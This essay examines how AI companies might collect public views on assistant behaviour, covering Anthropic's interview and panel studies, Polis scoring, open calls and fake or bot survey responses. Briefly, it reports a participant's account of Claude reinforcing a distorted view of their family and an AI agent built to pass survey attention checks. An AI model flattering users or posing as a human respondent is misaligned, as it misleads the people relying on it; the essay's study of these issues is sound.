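The mix of countries explains very little of the gap of nearly 42 points. About 23,000 of the volunteers lived in North America, and 24.6% of them raised jobs or the economy, compared with 22.3% of all volunteers. Using only the North Americans would therefore narrow the gap by about two points.

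How answers are coded can shift a figure by much more. When Claude classified answers to the question about concerns, 26.7% of volunteers mentioned unreliability. The figure rose to 37% when Claude searched the same interviews in full for people who described unreliability as a harm.

Self-selection may still help explain why unreliability came first among the volunteers. Of those who raised it as a harm, 79% had experienced it directly, and people who never use AI have fewer chances to notice errors such as invented citations. The panel's fixed list of 20 harms could also have contributed, because panel members could not have chosen unreliability if it was not on the list.

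The hopes differ partly because Anthropic asked the volunteers what AI would do "for you", which encourages personal answers such as leaving work on time. Volunteers who wanted AI to cure diseases for everyone mostly fell under "societal transformation", the main hope of only 9.4%. Many others might have ticked "curing diseases" if they had seen it on a list.

The sharpest apparent contradiction concerns emotional support. Personal transformation, which includes therapeutic support and companionship, ranked second among the volunteers' hopes, while therapy and reducing loneliness ranked lowest among the panel's. But only 21% of the volunteers in that category wanted help with their mental health, and 5% wanted a romantic connection with AI. As shares of all the volunteers, these are

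$$0.137 \times 0.21 \approx 2.9\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.137 \times 0.05 \approx 0.7\%.$$

The category ranked second because it also included self-understanding, changing habits and physical health. Splitting it into separate hopes would have put therapy near the bottom of the volunteers' list too. But 16% of volunteers described emotional support as a benefit somewhere in their interviews, so a different way of counting could have made it look five times as common.

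Self-selection is a more convincing explanation for the volunteers' general optimism. Claude rated every transcript from 1 to 7, and at least 60% of participants in every country scored 5 or more. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys. In the Pew survey, 9% were more excited than concerned about AI and 52% were more concerned than excited. Another 37% chose a middle answer, which explains some of the gap between 9% and 60%, but not why all five surveys, with their different wordings, found more negative views than positive ones. Starting the interview with a magic-wand question may also have raised the scores, but it probably could not have reversed the balance of opinion alone.

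### Heavy users and non-users in the same survey

The Public Record is a cleaner test of how self-selection would affect results, because all its respondents answered the same questions in the same country within six weeks. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. The gap was also 16 points for cognitive dependency, which worried 46% of daily work users and 62% of people who never used AI at work.

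Support for government involvement in AI varied little with how much people used AI. It was 71% among all respondents and 74% among "integrated users", who used AI at least once a day for work and at least once a day for personal purposes. Integrated users are a narrower group than daily work users, some of whom never use a chatbot at home. The 71% includes integrated users, but they made up only about 6% of Americans, and excluding them would lower the figure to 70.8%.

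Suppose a company had put both questions on an open form, and heavy users had sent nine in ten of the replies. If respondents were typical of their groups, the form would have shown

$$0.90 \times 54 + 0.10 \times 70 = 55.6\%$$

worried about job loss, which is about 8 points below the panel's 64%. For government involvement it would have shown

$$0.90 \times 74 + 0.10 \times 70.8 = 73.7\%,$$

less than 3 points above the panel's 71%. The same lopsided set of replies would seriously understate one opinion and give a usable estimate of the other.

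The 3-point difference may be partly chance. There were 2,717 integrated users, so their figure would have a margin of error of around 2 points even if they were a random sample. They differed more from everyone else on some other questions about governing AI. They trusted every institution more, including AI companies, and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. A company therefore could not assume that an open form would give representative answers to every question about regulation.

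This test covers only self-selection by AI use. The daily users in YouGov's panel had not volunteered to discuss AI with Claude, and those who would may differ from other daily users. The volunteers could also differ from the public in age, occupation or politics, and a comparison by AI use would miss the effects of those differences.

The interviews alone could have suggested that heavier AI use goes with more worry. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that volunteers were more worried about their own jobs if they worked in occupations where people use Claude for more of the tasks. Those in the top quarter by this measure mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the bottom quarter. People also worried more the more AI had sped up their work, although those it had slowed down were worried too.

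Both findings could be correct. Exposure describes an occupation, while the panel survey asked how often each person used AI. The interviews also counted fears about the participant's own job, which is narrower than worry about job loss in general. In the panel survey, Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than those with a high school education or less, which is consistent with the interviews. But the interviews included only AI users, so they could not have revealed the 70%. Anthropic recommends confirming the interview findings with structured surveys that ask about these topics directly.

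### "Nationally representative", plus or minus 0.6 points

Anthropic describes the Public Record as "nationally representative". Pew Research Center uses the same phrase for its American Trends Panel, whose members it selects at random. The Public Record's YouGov respondents had joined an opt-in panel, and Anthropic's use of the phrase means that the sample matches census figures for state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The target population is also unclear. In its appendix, Anthropic describes a survey of the "internet population" but says that the weights make it representative of all US residents aged 16 and over. That includes people who are never online, who had no chance of taking part.

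The weights don't account for AI use, although Anthropic's own results show that AI use predicts people's worries. Pauketat and colleagues found that online panels can differ greatly in their members' experience with AI. If people who use AI daily for work replaced non-users in a tenth of YouGov's sample, the survey would understate worry about job loss by 1.6 points. That error is small for most purposes, but nearly three times the stated margin of 0.6 points.

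The margin does seem to allow for the uneven weights. For 51,993 people who all count equally, the usual formula gives 0.43 points. A margin of 0.6 implies an effective sample size of about

$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.006}\right)^2 \approx 27{,}000,$$

or roughly half the actual number. This is what one would expect from a design that gave small states far more respondents than their populations warranted and then weighted them back down.

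It still treats the panel as a random draw. An error of 5.8 points, the average for opt-in samples in Pew's benchmark test, would make a figure near 50% only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 74 people. YouGov's panel may well be more accurate, but the appendix reports no comparison with outside figures. The only limitation it lists is that the survey captured opinion in late 2025.

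A 6-point error would not change the main findings that most Americans want the government involved and few trust AI companies to make decisions about AI. The ranking of the states is much less reliable. Worry about job loss ran from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, but the margins of error for individual states reached 9.1 points, not counting any bias. With 52 samples, chance alone would push some towards the top and bottom of the ranking.

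### Anthropic's part in the results

Anthropic sponsored both studies, and in one of them its product, Claude, also interviewed the participants and coded their answers. Some participants treated the interviewer and the product as the same. One in South Korea told the interviewer about confiding in "you", meaning Claude, instead of in a friend, and losing the friend. People may speak more kindly about AI when an AI is asking, a problem that YouGov's questionnaire avoids.

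Claude's coding could introduce its own errors, which researchers can check for by having people code a sample of the answers. In one of its opt-in surveys, Pew Research Center had two people independently code 300 written answers, and their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If outside coders did the same with a sample of the interviews, readers could see whether people and Claude agree on what counts as a positive view of AI.

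Only 15% of panel respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, and 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three ways to make AI serve humanity. Publishing these figures is some evidence that Anthropic, the survey's sponsor, did not hide unfavorable results. But support for regulation also suits the company, which cites the survey alongside its own proposals for mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous systems. A sponsor can influence a survey by choosing its topics, even if it reports every answer accurately.

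Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses its research to change Claude's behaviour, design new evaluations and improve its products. The article on the interviews says that they reinforced existing work and raised new questions, and it announces a further study of users' wellbeing, but it names no rule that changed. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) later examined about 2,000 users and found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

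Neither study could have settled much of what a behaviour document should say, because both asked mainly about AI's place in people's lives and in society. Anthropic had asked about rules more directly in an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI. The interviews came closest to that subject when volunteers complained about how models respond. Claude coded 11.7% of volunteers as worried that AI is too restricted or paternalistic, and 10.8% as worried that it is too agreeable and does not push back. One participant said that Claude had reinforced a distorted view of their family and should have been more critical. People writing rules for Claude can learn from such an account, but they cannot use the two percentages to decide where to set a default, because nobody asked the participants to choose between a model that challenges them more and one that defers to them more.

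The Public Record could have asked Americans to make such a choice, for example by asking how AI should handle contested political topics and offering "set out both sides" as one of the answers. Anthropic could then have compared the answers of daily users with those of people who never use AI, on a subject that its constitution for Claude has to address.

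## Running an open call for views

The people in Anthropic's panel survey could react only to the hopes and harms Anthropic had listed. An open call with a blank text box can bring in answers its organisers never thought of, and it lets anyone who hears about it speak. A company should design the call around those two strengths and use a random sample to estimate what percentage of the public holds each view.

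### How many people it takes to find a rare view

Suppose that a share $p$ of the population holds some view. If $n$ people take part, and holders are as likely to take part as anyone else, the chance of including at least one holder is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If one person in 1,000 holds a view, the chance of including at least one such person is 6% for a random panel of 60 and 63% for a random sample of 1,000. A random sample of about 3,000 is enough for a 95% chance. Among 80,000 people, about 80 would hold the view, and the chance of missing them all is negligible.

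Self-selection does little to change this. If people who hold the view were only a tenth as likely to reply as other people, 80,000 replies would still include about eight of them, and the chance of getting none would be 0.03%. But more replies won't help if the people who hold the view never hear of the call. A company that advertises only inside its app will miss people who stopped using the app because of its politics.

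Someone who holds the rare view also has to mention it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations on Polis, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Only 15.8% of participants wrote a statement. If people who hold the rare view write at the same rate, the chance that it appears among 1,000 participants falls from 63% to about 15%.

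Organisers can gauge how much they are still missing by estimating the chance that the next reply will contain a new reason. They sort the replies by the reason each one gives, count the reasons that came up exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of replies. For example, 200 such reasons among 100,000 replies would give a chance of about 0.2%. The estimate applies only to further replies from people like those who have already replied.

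### Writing the call

For example, a call could ask people what an assistant should do when a user wants its opinion on a contested political question, why, and in what situations their answer would be different. It should not ask for a yes or no. The situations may be the most useful part, because staff writing a rule need to know where it would fail. If the form also lists options, the blank box should come before them so that they don't steer what people write.

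Asking respondents a few questions about their age, region and AI use lets organisers see which groups are missing while there is still time to reach them. Age-Friendly AI, an Irish research programme, renewed its 2026 call for older people's views and asked particularly for more replies from regional areas (Goron, *Research programme looks for older people's views on future of AI*). Its form is short, anonymous and online. A paper form and a phone number would probably bring in views that a website cannot, especially from older people.

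People deciding whether to spend twenty minutes on a reply also need to know what is still undecided, who will read their reply and when the decision will be made. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, arranged part of this before a 2023 exercise on AI risks. According to its report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), OpenAI agreed to consider the results, respond to them and meet some of the participants.

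Someone then has to read every reply. At two minutes each, 80,000 replies take about 2,700 hours, well over a year of one person's working time. Software can sort them by theme, but it may group a rare view with a common one and so hide the views the call was meant to find. People should at least read the replies that fit no theme and a sample from each theme.

### From statements to a map of opinion

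Polis has participants do some of the sorting. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who helped to build the software, describe in *Polis* how it works. The organiser writes an introduction and some seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. The median organiser in Gelauff's collection wrote 23 seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone else's, which leaves little room for arguments. Under strict moderation, a new statement stays hidden until the organiser approves it.

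The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are empty. Three-quarters would be empty in a conversation with 128 statements and 32.5 votes per participant, which are Gelauff's median figures. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If eight people have agreed with it and two have disagreed, everyone who has not voted on it gets 0.6. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that some other platforms instead predict a missing vote from the participant's other votes. Polis generally leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes. This can exclude many people, since a quarter of Gelauff's participants cast six or fewer votes in their first session and few returned for another.

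Each remaining participant is now a row of 128 numbers, too many to plot. Principal component analysis reduces the row to two. It finds the direction in which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and uses each person's positions along the two as coordinates on a map. If people who want an opinionated assistant also tend to want one that argues back, they will end up on the same side of the map. People who cast few votes have mostly average values and would bunch in the middle, so Polis multiplies their distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 32 of the 128 statements, this doubles the distance.

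Polis then groups the points on the map using a method called k-means. The method places a few centres on the map, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. Before doing this, Polis merges neighbouring points into up to 100 small clusters to save computing time. It tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.

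### Scoring agreement across groups

Once it has the groups, Polis can rank statements by how well they do in all of them. Let $N_g$ be the number of votes on a statement within group $g$, and $A_g$ the number of those that agree. The score is the product over the groups,

$$\text{score} = \prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}.$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 make the fraction one half when nobody in the group has voted. Here are invented votes from two groups on three statements.

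| The assistant should ... | Group A | Group B | All votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give its opinion when asked | 189 of 198 agree | 9 of 48 agree | 80% agree | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| set out both sides first | 139 of 198 agree | 39 of 48 agree | 72% agree | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |
| explain how training may affect its answer | 3 of 3 agree | 2 of 2 agree | 100% agree | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |

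Giving an opinion ranks above setting out both sides in a simple count, but it scores lower because most of group B objects to it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is designed so that one small, united group can keep a statement from scoring well, whatever the others think.

The score has an advantage for an open call because group sizes hardly affect it. If a newspaper article doubled the size of group A by bringing in people who voted like its existing members, overall support for giving an opinion would rise from 80% to 87%, but its score would stay at 0.19. But a group whose members never took part would still have no influence on the result.

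The statement in the last row of the table ranks first with only five votes, which shows a weakness in the scoring. Organisers should therefore require a minimum number of votes before ranking a statement, particularly one that arrives late. They also should not compare scores between conversations with different numbers of groups. Two evenly split groups give a score of 0.25, while four groups that are each 70% in favour give 0.24.

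Ranking statements by agreement also hides conflicts. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic used Polis to write principles and then trained a model on them. It left out a statement that put the common good above individual rights, and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across the groups. For anyone writing rules, the statements that divided people deserve as careful a reading as those ranked highest.

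### What the software and the organiser decide

The map depends partly on the software's settings. Polis always looks for at least two groups, so it will nearly always report a division, even among people who broadly agree. It reported exactly two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a count. The software also updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, he got the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in 9. He does not claim that his groups are better, but the agreement score depends on the groups, so an organiser can regroup the votes in several ways to see which statements still score near the top.

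Small conversations need particular caution. The Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan used Polis for a consultation on regulating AI, for which *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports 104 online voters and five opinion groups. That is an average of about 21 people per group, before excluding anyone who cast too few votes.

Polis also selects which statements to show people, using weights based on each statement's votes so far. By Gelauff's calculation, a statement with ten votes, all in favour, gets 121 times the weight of a comparable one with ten votes against. Participants therefore see fewer statements that nobody likes, but an unpopular view can disappear after a handful of votes, which is a problem when a call is meant to find rare views. From March 2025 to July 2026, a software bug made the weights equal, so organisers comparing a conversation from that period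 with another should check which statements participants saw.

Organisers have a large influence through moderation. Across 112 of the conversations, they rejected about 45% of submitted statements, although a few big conversations account for much of that. The median rejection rate in open-ended conversations, where new statements kept appearing, was 30%. Participants never learn whether the organiser accepted their statement. A call that promises people a say would do better to publish the rejected statements with the reasons.

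Limiting the number of statements gives a fuller table of votes but leaves less room for views the organisers had not expected. In conversations with few enough statements to finish, the median participant voted on 93% of them, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations. They also cast more votes, 33 against 27, in the same time, just under four minutes. Gelauff suspects that people are more likely to continue when they can reach the end, but nobody has tested this in a controlled trial.

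### Choosing between two statements at a time

All Our Ideas, another site where participants can add statements, shows visitors two statements side by side, asks which they prefer, and ranks each statement by how often it wins. Like Polis, it is a wiki survey, a questionnaire that its respondents help to write. Small and colleagues consider All Our Ideas ideal when people accept most of the ideas but disagree about priorities. Because the ranking is relative, a statement that most people reject could still win most of its contests if they dislike the alternatives more. On Polis, by contrast, someone can agree with fifty statements without revealing which one matters to them.

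The Collective Intelligence Project used All Our Ideas for its 2023 exercise with OpenAI. It recruited 1,000 Americans to match the population on age, gender, income and region, so this was not an open call, but it shows what can be gained by letting participants submit their own statements. The organisers wrote 92 seed statements about making AI safe, and participants added 44 that passed moderation. Participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked statements, which would happen about 0.3% of the time if authorship made no difference. Their statements may be closer to how other participants think. Chance could also explain some of the effect, because statements added late may be compared fewer times, which makes extreme scores more likely. The lowest-ranked statement, a badly typed demand to let AI "run wild", also reads like a participant's.

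The winning statement warned against relying too much on AI that people do not understand. The organisers had planned to find risks that researchers could test models for, but concluded that the public cared more about oversight, so letting people write their own statements changed the focus of the exercise. The organisers had also removed some statements they considered impossible to act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Keeping that statement out of the vote may be reasonable, but a report on what people think about AI should mention that someone expressed this view.

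### Which opinions reach the report

Decision-makers will read only a handful of the hundreds of statements, so the rule for picking them matters. Suppose 100 people vote and the report has room for five statements. Picking the five with the most support could give five versions of one idea, all popular with the same 60 people, and leave the other 40 with nothing they agree with. A cross-group rule picks statements that are popular in every group. Proportional representation allows one statement for every 20 people, so if any 20 people all approve of the same statement, the report should include a statement that at least one of them approves of.

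Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared such rules on answers from representative samples of Americans to six questions about protests. On the more controversial questions, picking the most popular statements left at least as many people with nothing they approved of as picking at random did. The cross-group rule did better, and the proportional rules did better still when the list was very short. No rule was best on every criterion, but the one Hafid and colleagues designed had the best balance for short lists, on their own measures. Only two of the six questions were controversial, and the software had predicted most of the votes, but they report similar results for a British online assembly with complete votes.

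The voting method can also affect the result. Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, asked 114 American internet users how a model should interpret a clip from a presidential debate. After discussing it, the users voted on four options, such as using more specific facts or analysing the speakers' emotions. Some used quadratic voting, in which casting $n$ votes for an option takes $n^2$ credits. With 100 credits, a person could cast ten votes for one option or five for each of the four, so concentrating on a favourite yields fewer votes in total. Others used a weighted system without that penalty. The voting method significantly affected the outcomes, though the size of the effect is uncertain with only 114 people across four versions of the experiment. A company that lets the public vote on a rule should still choose the method before it sees the votes, and publish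 it.

### Whether everyone is owed a chance to speak

People affected by a decision may have a right to be heard on it, which is a stronger reason to invite everyone than finding new views. A few thousand well-chosen people would raise most of those views.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has made a related objection to letting small, randomly chosen panels decide for everyone else. Panel members change their minds as they learn, so their conclusions may no longer match what the rest of the public thinks, and everyone else has to defer to reasons they have never considered. Lafont supports using panels to inform public debate but not to replace it. If 60 people decided that assistants should not share political opinions, millions of others would live with a rule they had no part in making.

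This is a stronger argument against letting panels make decisions than for inviting comments through a form, because people who fill in the form haven't considered the panel's reasons either. A company would come closer to answering the objection if it published the main arguments and a draft rule, then invited replies before deciding.

People who dislike a company's product can arguably use another. The public's claim to a say therefore seems strongest for defaults that also affect people who don't use the product, such as the default on political opinions.

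There is some evidence that the process affects whether people accept decisions that go against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) presented 181 online workers with decisions on matters such as the minimum wage, all of which went against the participants' stated preferences. Some participants could first explore a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of those people describing their lives. This group rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust than participants who did not see the display. None of the participants had to live under the decisions, and people who did might be harder to win over. The gain came from hearing other people, which a company could offer by publishing replies that it had permission to share.

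A critic can point out that an equal invitation does not produce an equal say. In the invented open call, regular AI users sent 90% of the replies although they were 30% of adults. Each was therefore

$$\frac{0.90/0.30}{0.10/0.70} = 21$$

times as likely to be heard as an adult who rarely used AI. Inside a conversation the gap continues. Half of Gelauff's participants cast 28 votes or fewer in their first session, while a tenth cast at least 136. Everyone gets one vote per statement, but persistent participants vote on many statements that the others never reach. A random sample gives people a more equal chance of influence.

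The other common criticism is that consultation can be just for show. Some of Sharma and colleagues' participants doubted that anyone would put their decisions into a model. Fulay and colleagues' result could add to this worry, because a well-made display might raise people's trust in a decision their views never influenced. Organisers can respond by stating before the call opens what replies could change, and by listing afterwards what changed.

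*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a randomly selected council of 100 Americans choose three AI constitutions, and that companies have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. Anyone could propose a constitution to the council by collecting 100,000 electronic signatures. This threshold favours people who are already organised. A view held by one in 1,000 of the 260 million adults in the US has 260,000 supporters, and 38% of them would have to sign.

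### Open calls about AI in 2026

Public bodies invited comments on AI several times in 2026, mostly about rules for companies. One call, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), came close to the running example. The FTC, which protects American consumers, proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be breaking the law if they distorted their models' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. It requested comments on 1 July (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026) and gave the public until 31 July to respond (FTC, 2026).

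Anyone could comment, and the agency promised to post the comments online, where outsiders could read and count them. The agency also published a draft, which gave people specific wording to criticise. The invitation was less neutral. The chairman asked for experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", which assumes that it happens, and said the input would help form a policy that advanced the president's goals. People who thought chatbots were already fair could say so, but would have had less reason to reply.

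Canada's government ran an online survey on AI transparency until 23 September. All citizens and permanent residents could respond, and the government also sought input from businesses, researchers and Indigenous groups, according to BetaKit's *Have thoughts on AI transparency?*. The topics included how people can tell they are dealing with an AI system, which could be directly relevant to how a model should behave. The government published a discussion paper with the survey and warned that it might use AI to process the answers.

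The announcements of these calls went out before the calls closed, so they could not include turnout. Published totals may also count something other than replies. The wider Irish programme behind the call to older people reports engaging more than 85,000 people since 2021, but that figure covers years of learning activities, not replies to the form.

AI companies have said more about their recruited studies than about their open forms. OpenAI, for example, described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said that early findings had led to some changes in the Model Spec, but admitted that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A similar account of the comments on the Spec would list how many people submitted them, which objections were new and which sentences changed as a result.

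### Forms for supporters

Advocacy groups also publish forms that look like open calls. The American media-reform group Free Press introduces its survey, *Your Thoughts on AI*, by saying that the industry's growth "has invaded so many areas of our lives" and mentioning the environmental risks of data centres. It then asks people which "concerns" describe how AI affects them. Some of the answers are favourable, such as help with planning trips, but respondents can only list them as concerns. They must give their name, email address and ZIP code, and will receive the group's updates. The group may deliver completed surveys to politicians and regulators.

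A campaign can legitimately use a form like this to recruit supporters and show officials that they exist. The form can also collect useful accounts, for example from people who live beside a new data centre. If the group emails it to its members, the percentages will describe only the members who chose to answer. A neutral call would ask how AI affects people's lives, if at all, before describing any risks. It would make contact details optional and go to people on both sides of the argument.

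A petition leaves even less room for disagreement. In *Sign the petition for safe, fair and accountable AI*, the Australian consumer group CHOICE asks visitors to call for strong laws on AI's risks to consumers. CHOICE has already written the wording, and visitors can respond only by signing. The number of signatures would show how many people were willing to sign, but not how many read the petition and left because they disagreed.

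## Keeping out fake, organised and machine-written responses

Anyone who counts signatures or replies assumes that each one came from a different person who meant it, but an open online form cannot guarantee this. One person may answer many times. Someone may answer under invented names, or in the names of real people who know nothing about it. A campaign may persuade thousands of supporters to send the same reply. A language model may write an answer, whether or not a real person agrees with it.

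### Real people, mobilised by a campaign

Campaigns are the hardest of these to handle fairly, because nobody involved need have done anything wrong. Suppose the invented open call has received its 100,000 replies, 52% of them yes, when a group that wants opinionated assistants emails its members. Another 20,000 people fill in the form and all say yes. The result rises to

$$\frac{52{,}000 + 20{,}000}{120{,}000} = 60\%.$$

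Each new reply comes from a real adult who holds the view. Urging supporters to speak up is ordinary politics, and a company that deleted their replies would be silencing people it had invited to comment. But the figure rose from 52% to 60% without anyone changing their mind. The increase depends on how many email addresses the group had and whether its opponents had a list too. The 20,000 replies show that the group can mobilise 20,000 people, and perhaps why those people care, but they are almost no evidence of what adults in general think.

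### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, took public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

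The broadband industry had funded a secret campaign for repeal. Large internet providers paid more than $4 million to lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers, and these firms produced 8.5 million fake comments, according to *AG Report* (Today's General Counsel, 2021). Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that 8.5 million of the fakes used real people's names and personal information without their consent. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and disgorgement, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

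Supporters of the net neutrality rules faked comments too. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million.

If the lead generators had really asked 8.5 million people and sent in comments only for those who agreed, they would have run an ordinary campaign, honest though misleading as a count. Real and fake campaigns look much the same from the outside, and requiring a name and address would not have exposed this one because the names and addresses were real. Both sides had similar numbers of fakes, so the fakes may have distorted the balance of opinion less than the total. They still made new arguments harder to find, because a reader had to get through more than five comments, on average, to find one that a person had chosen to send.

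### Paid respondents who do not mean it

Opt-in panels attract a different kind of false answer. Members earn a small reward for each survey, so some rush through as many as they can. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from six sources for Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything they were asked about. Between 4% and 7% of interviews from the opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% from each of two panels recruited at random addresses.

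Some plagiarised written answers were easy to spot. When the survey asked what people would like elected leaders in Washington to get done, some respondents apparently put the question into a search engine and pasted in what came up. Two-thirds of the plagiarised answers to that question were fragments of George Washington biographies.

Bogus respondents biased some results because they favoured positive answers instead of answering at random. Among them, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of the health care law that his predecessor had signed. Removing them lowered the share who said the country was heading in the right direction by 2 points in the opt-in panels and 4 points in a sample from a crowdsourcing website, but hardly changed the figures for party affiliation. Most of them passed the usual checks. When told to choose "Silver" to prove that they were paying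 attention, 84% did so, and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

An error of 2 points seldom matters for an opinion that half the country holds, but for a rare opinion it can be larger than the true figure. In December 2023 an opt-in poll reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that Pew put the same question, in the same words, to its randomly recruited panel and found 3%. If 3% is right and every insincere respondent agreed with the statement, about 17.5% of the young people in the opt-in poll must have been insincere. That is plausible, because in an earlier opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of those who gave an age under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

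*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways to remove bogus respondents from an opt-in survey with 11,114 respondents, conducted just after the 2024 presidential election. The first used four trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, and about 18% of respondents said yes to at least one. The second was a commercial screening service that looked for careless answers and suspicious devices, and nearly half the sample failed it. For the third, Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and looked them up in a national voter file.

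| | No screening | Trap questions | Screening service | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents left | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of an answer listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Checking names against the voter file made the data worse. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their details, and those who refused seem to have been more sincere. Of those who refused, 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter.

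The last row of the table shows that cleaning can make an estimate less accurate. Trump won by about 2 points, and every method moved the estimate further from that result. Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the sincere respondents, while bogus respondents tended to claim that they had voted for the winner. Before cleaning, these two errors had roughly cancelled out.

### What a few false answers do to a percentage

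Let $p$ be the share of genuine respondents who say yes, $a$ the fraction of all replies that are false, and $q$ the share of false replies that say yes. The published figure is $(1-a)p + aq$, which differs from $p$ by $a(q-p)$. If genuine respondents match the true 40% in the running example, and 5% of replies are automated and all say yes, the company will report

$$0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 1.00 = 0.43.$$

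Those 3 points are as large as the margin of error of a random sample of 1,000, and collecting more replies will not shrink them. If half the automated replies had said yes, the figure would have been 40.5%. To turn the 40% into a majority, someone would need to supply just over a sixth of all replies.

Weighting can make it much easier for false replies to change the result. In the earlier correction of the open call, each of the 10,000 respondents who rarely used AI counted as seven people, because the form had reached so few of them. Suppose people posing as members of this group submit 1,000 false replies, about 1% of the total, and all say yes. The group's share of yes answers rises from 34% to $4{,}400/11{,}000 = 40\%$, and the weighted result for all adults rises from 40% to 44.2%.

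This can happen without anyone planning it. Kennedy and colleagues found that 30% of bogus respondents called themselves Hispanic, compared with 10% of everyone in the study. Mercer suggests that bogus respondents may claim to belong to groups researchers want to reach, or may say yes to any yes-or-no question, including whether they are Hispanic.

### Language models that take surveys

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that could complete surveys by itself and tested it against the checks researchers use to catch inattentive or automated respondents. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, a figure also reported in 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer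 assume that a coherent response came from a person.

The experiment shows what an agent can do when given a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this falls far short of showing that agents can join a panel, build up a credible history there and answer repeatedly undetected. They also complain that nobody can check the central result because Westwood withheld his code. Publishing the code, however, would have given fraudsters a working tool. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of the reply's five signatories works for Prolific, the recruitment platform, and another used to advise it.

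Estimates of how often AI agents take part in surveys differ widely. In the preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that distinguished three AI agents from verified humans. The share of participants who failed ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If every agent fails and online participants fail by mistake as often as people tested in person, agents made up about 4% to 40% of participants, depending on the platform. The second assumption is doubtful because people hurrying through surveys at home probably make more mistakes.

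*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found much less cause for alarm among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and 1% or less everywhere else. The responses flagged as automated looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences in quality among human respondents were several times more important than the presence of agents.

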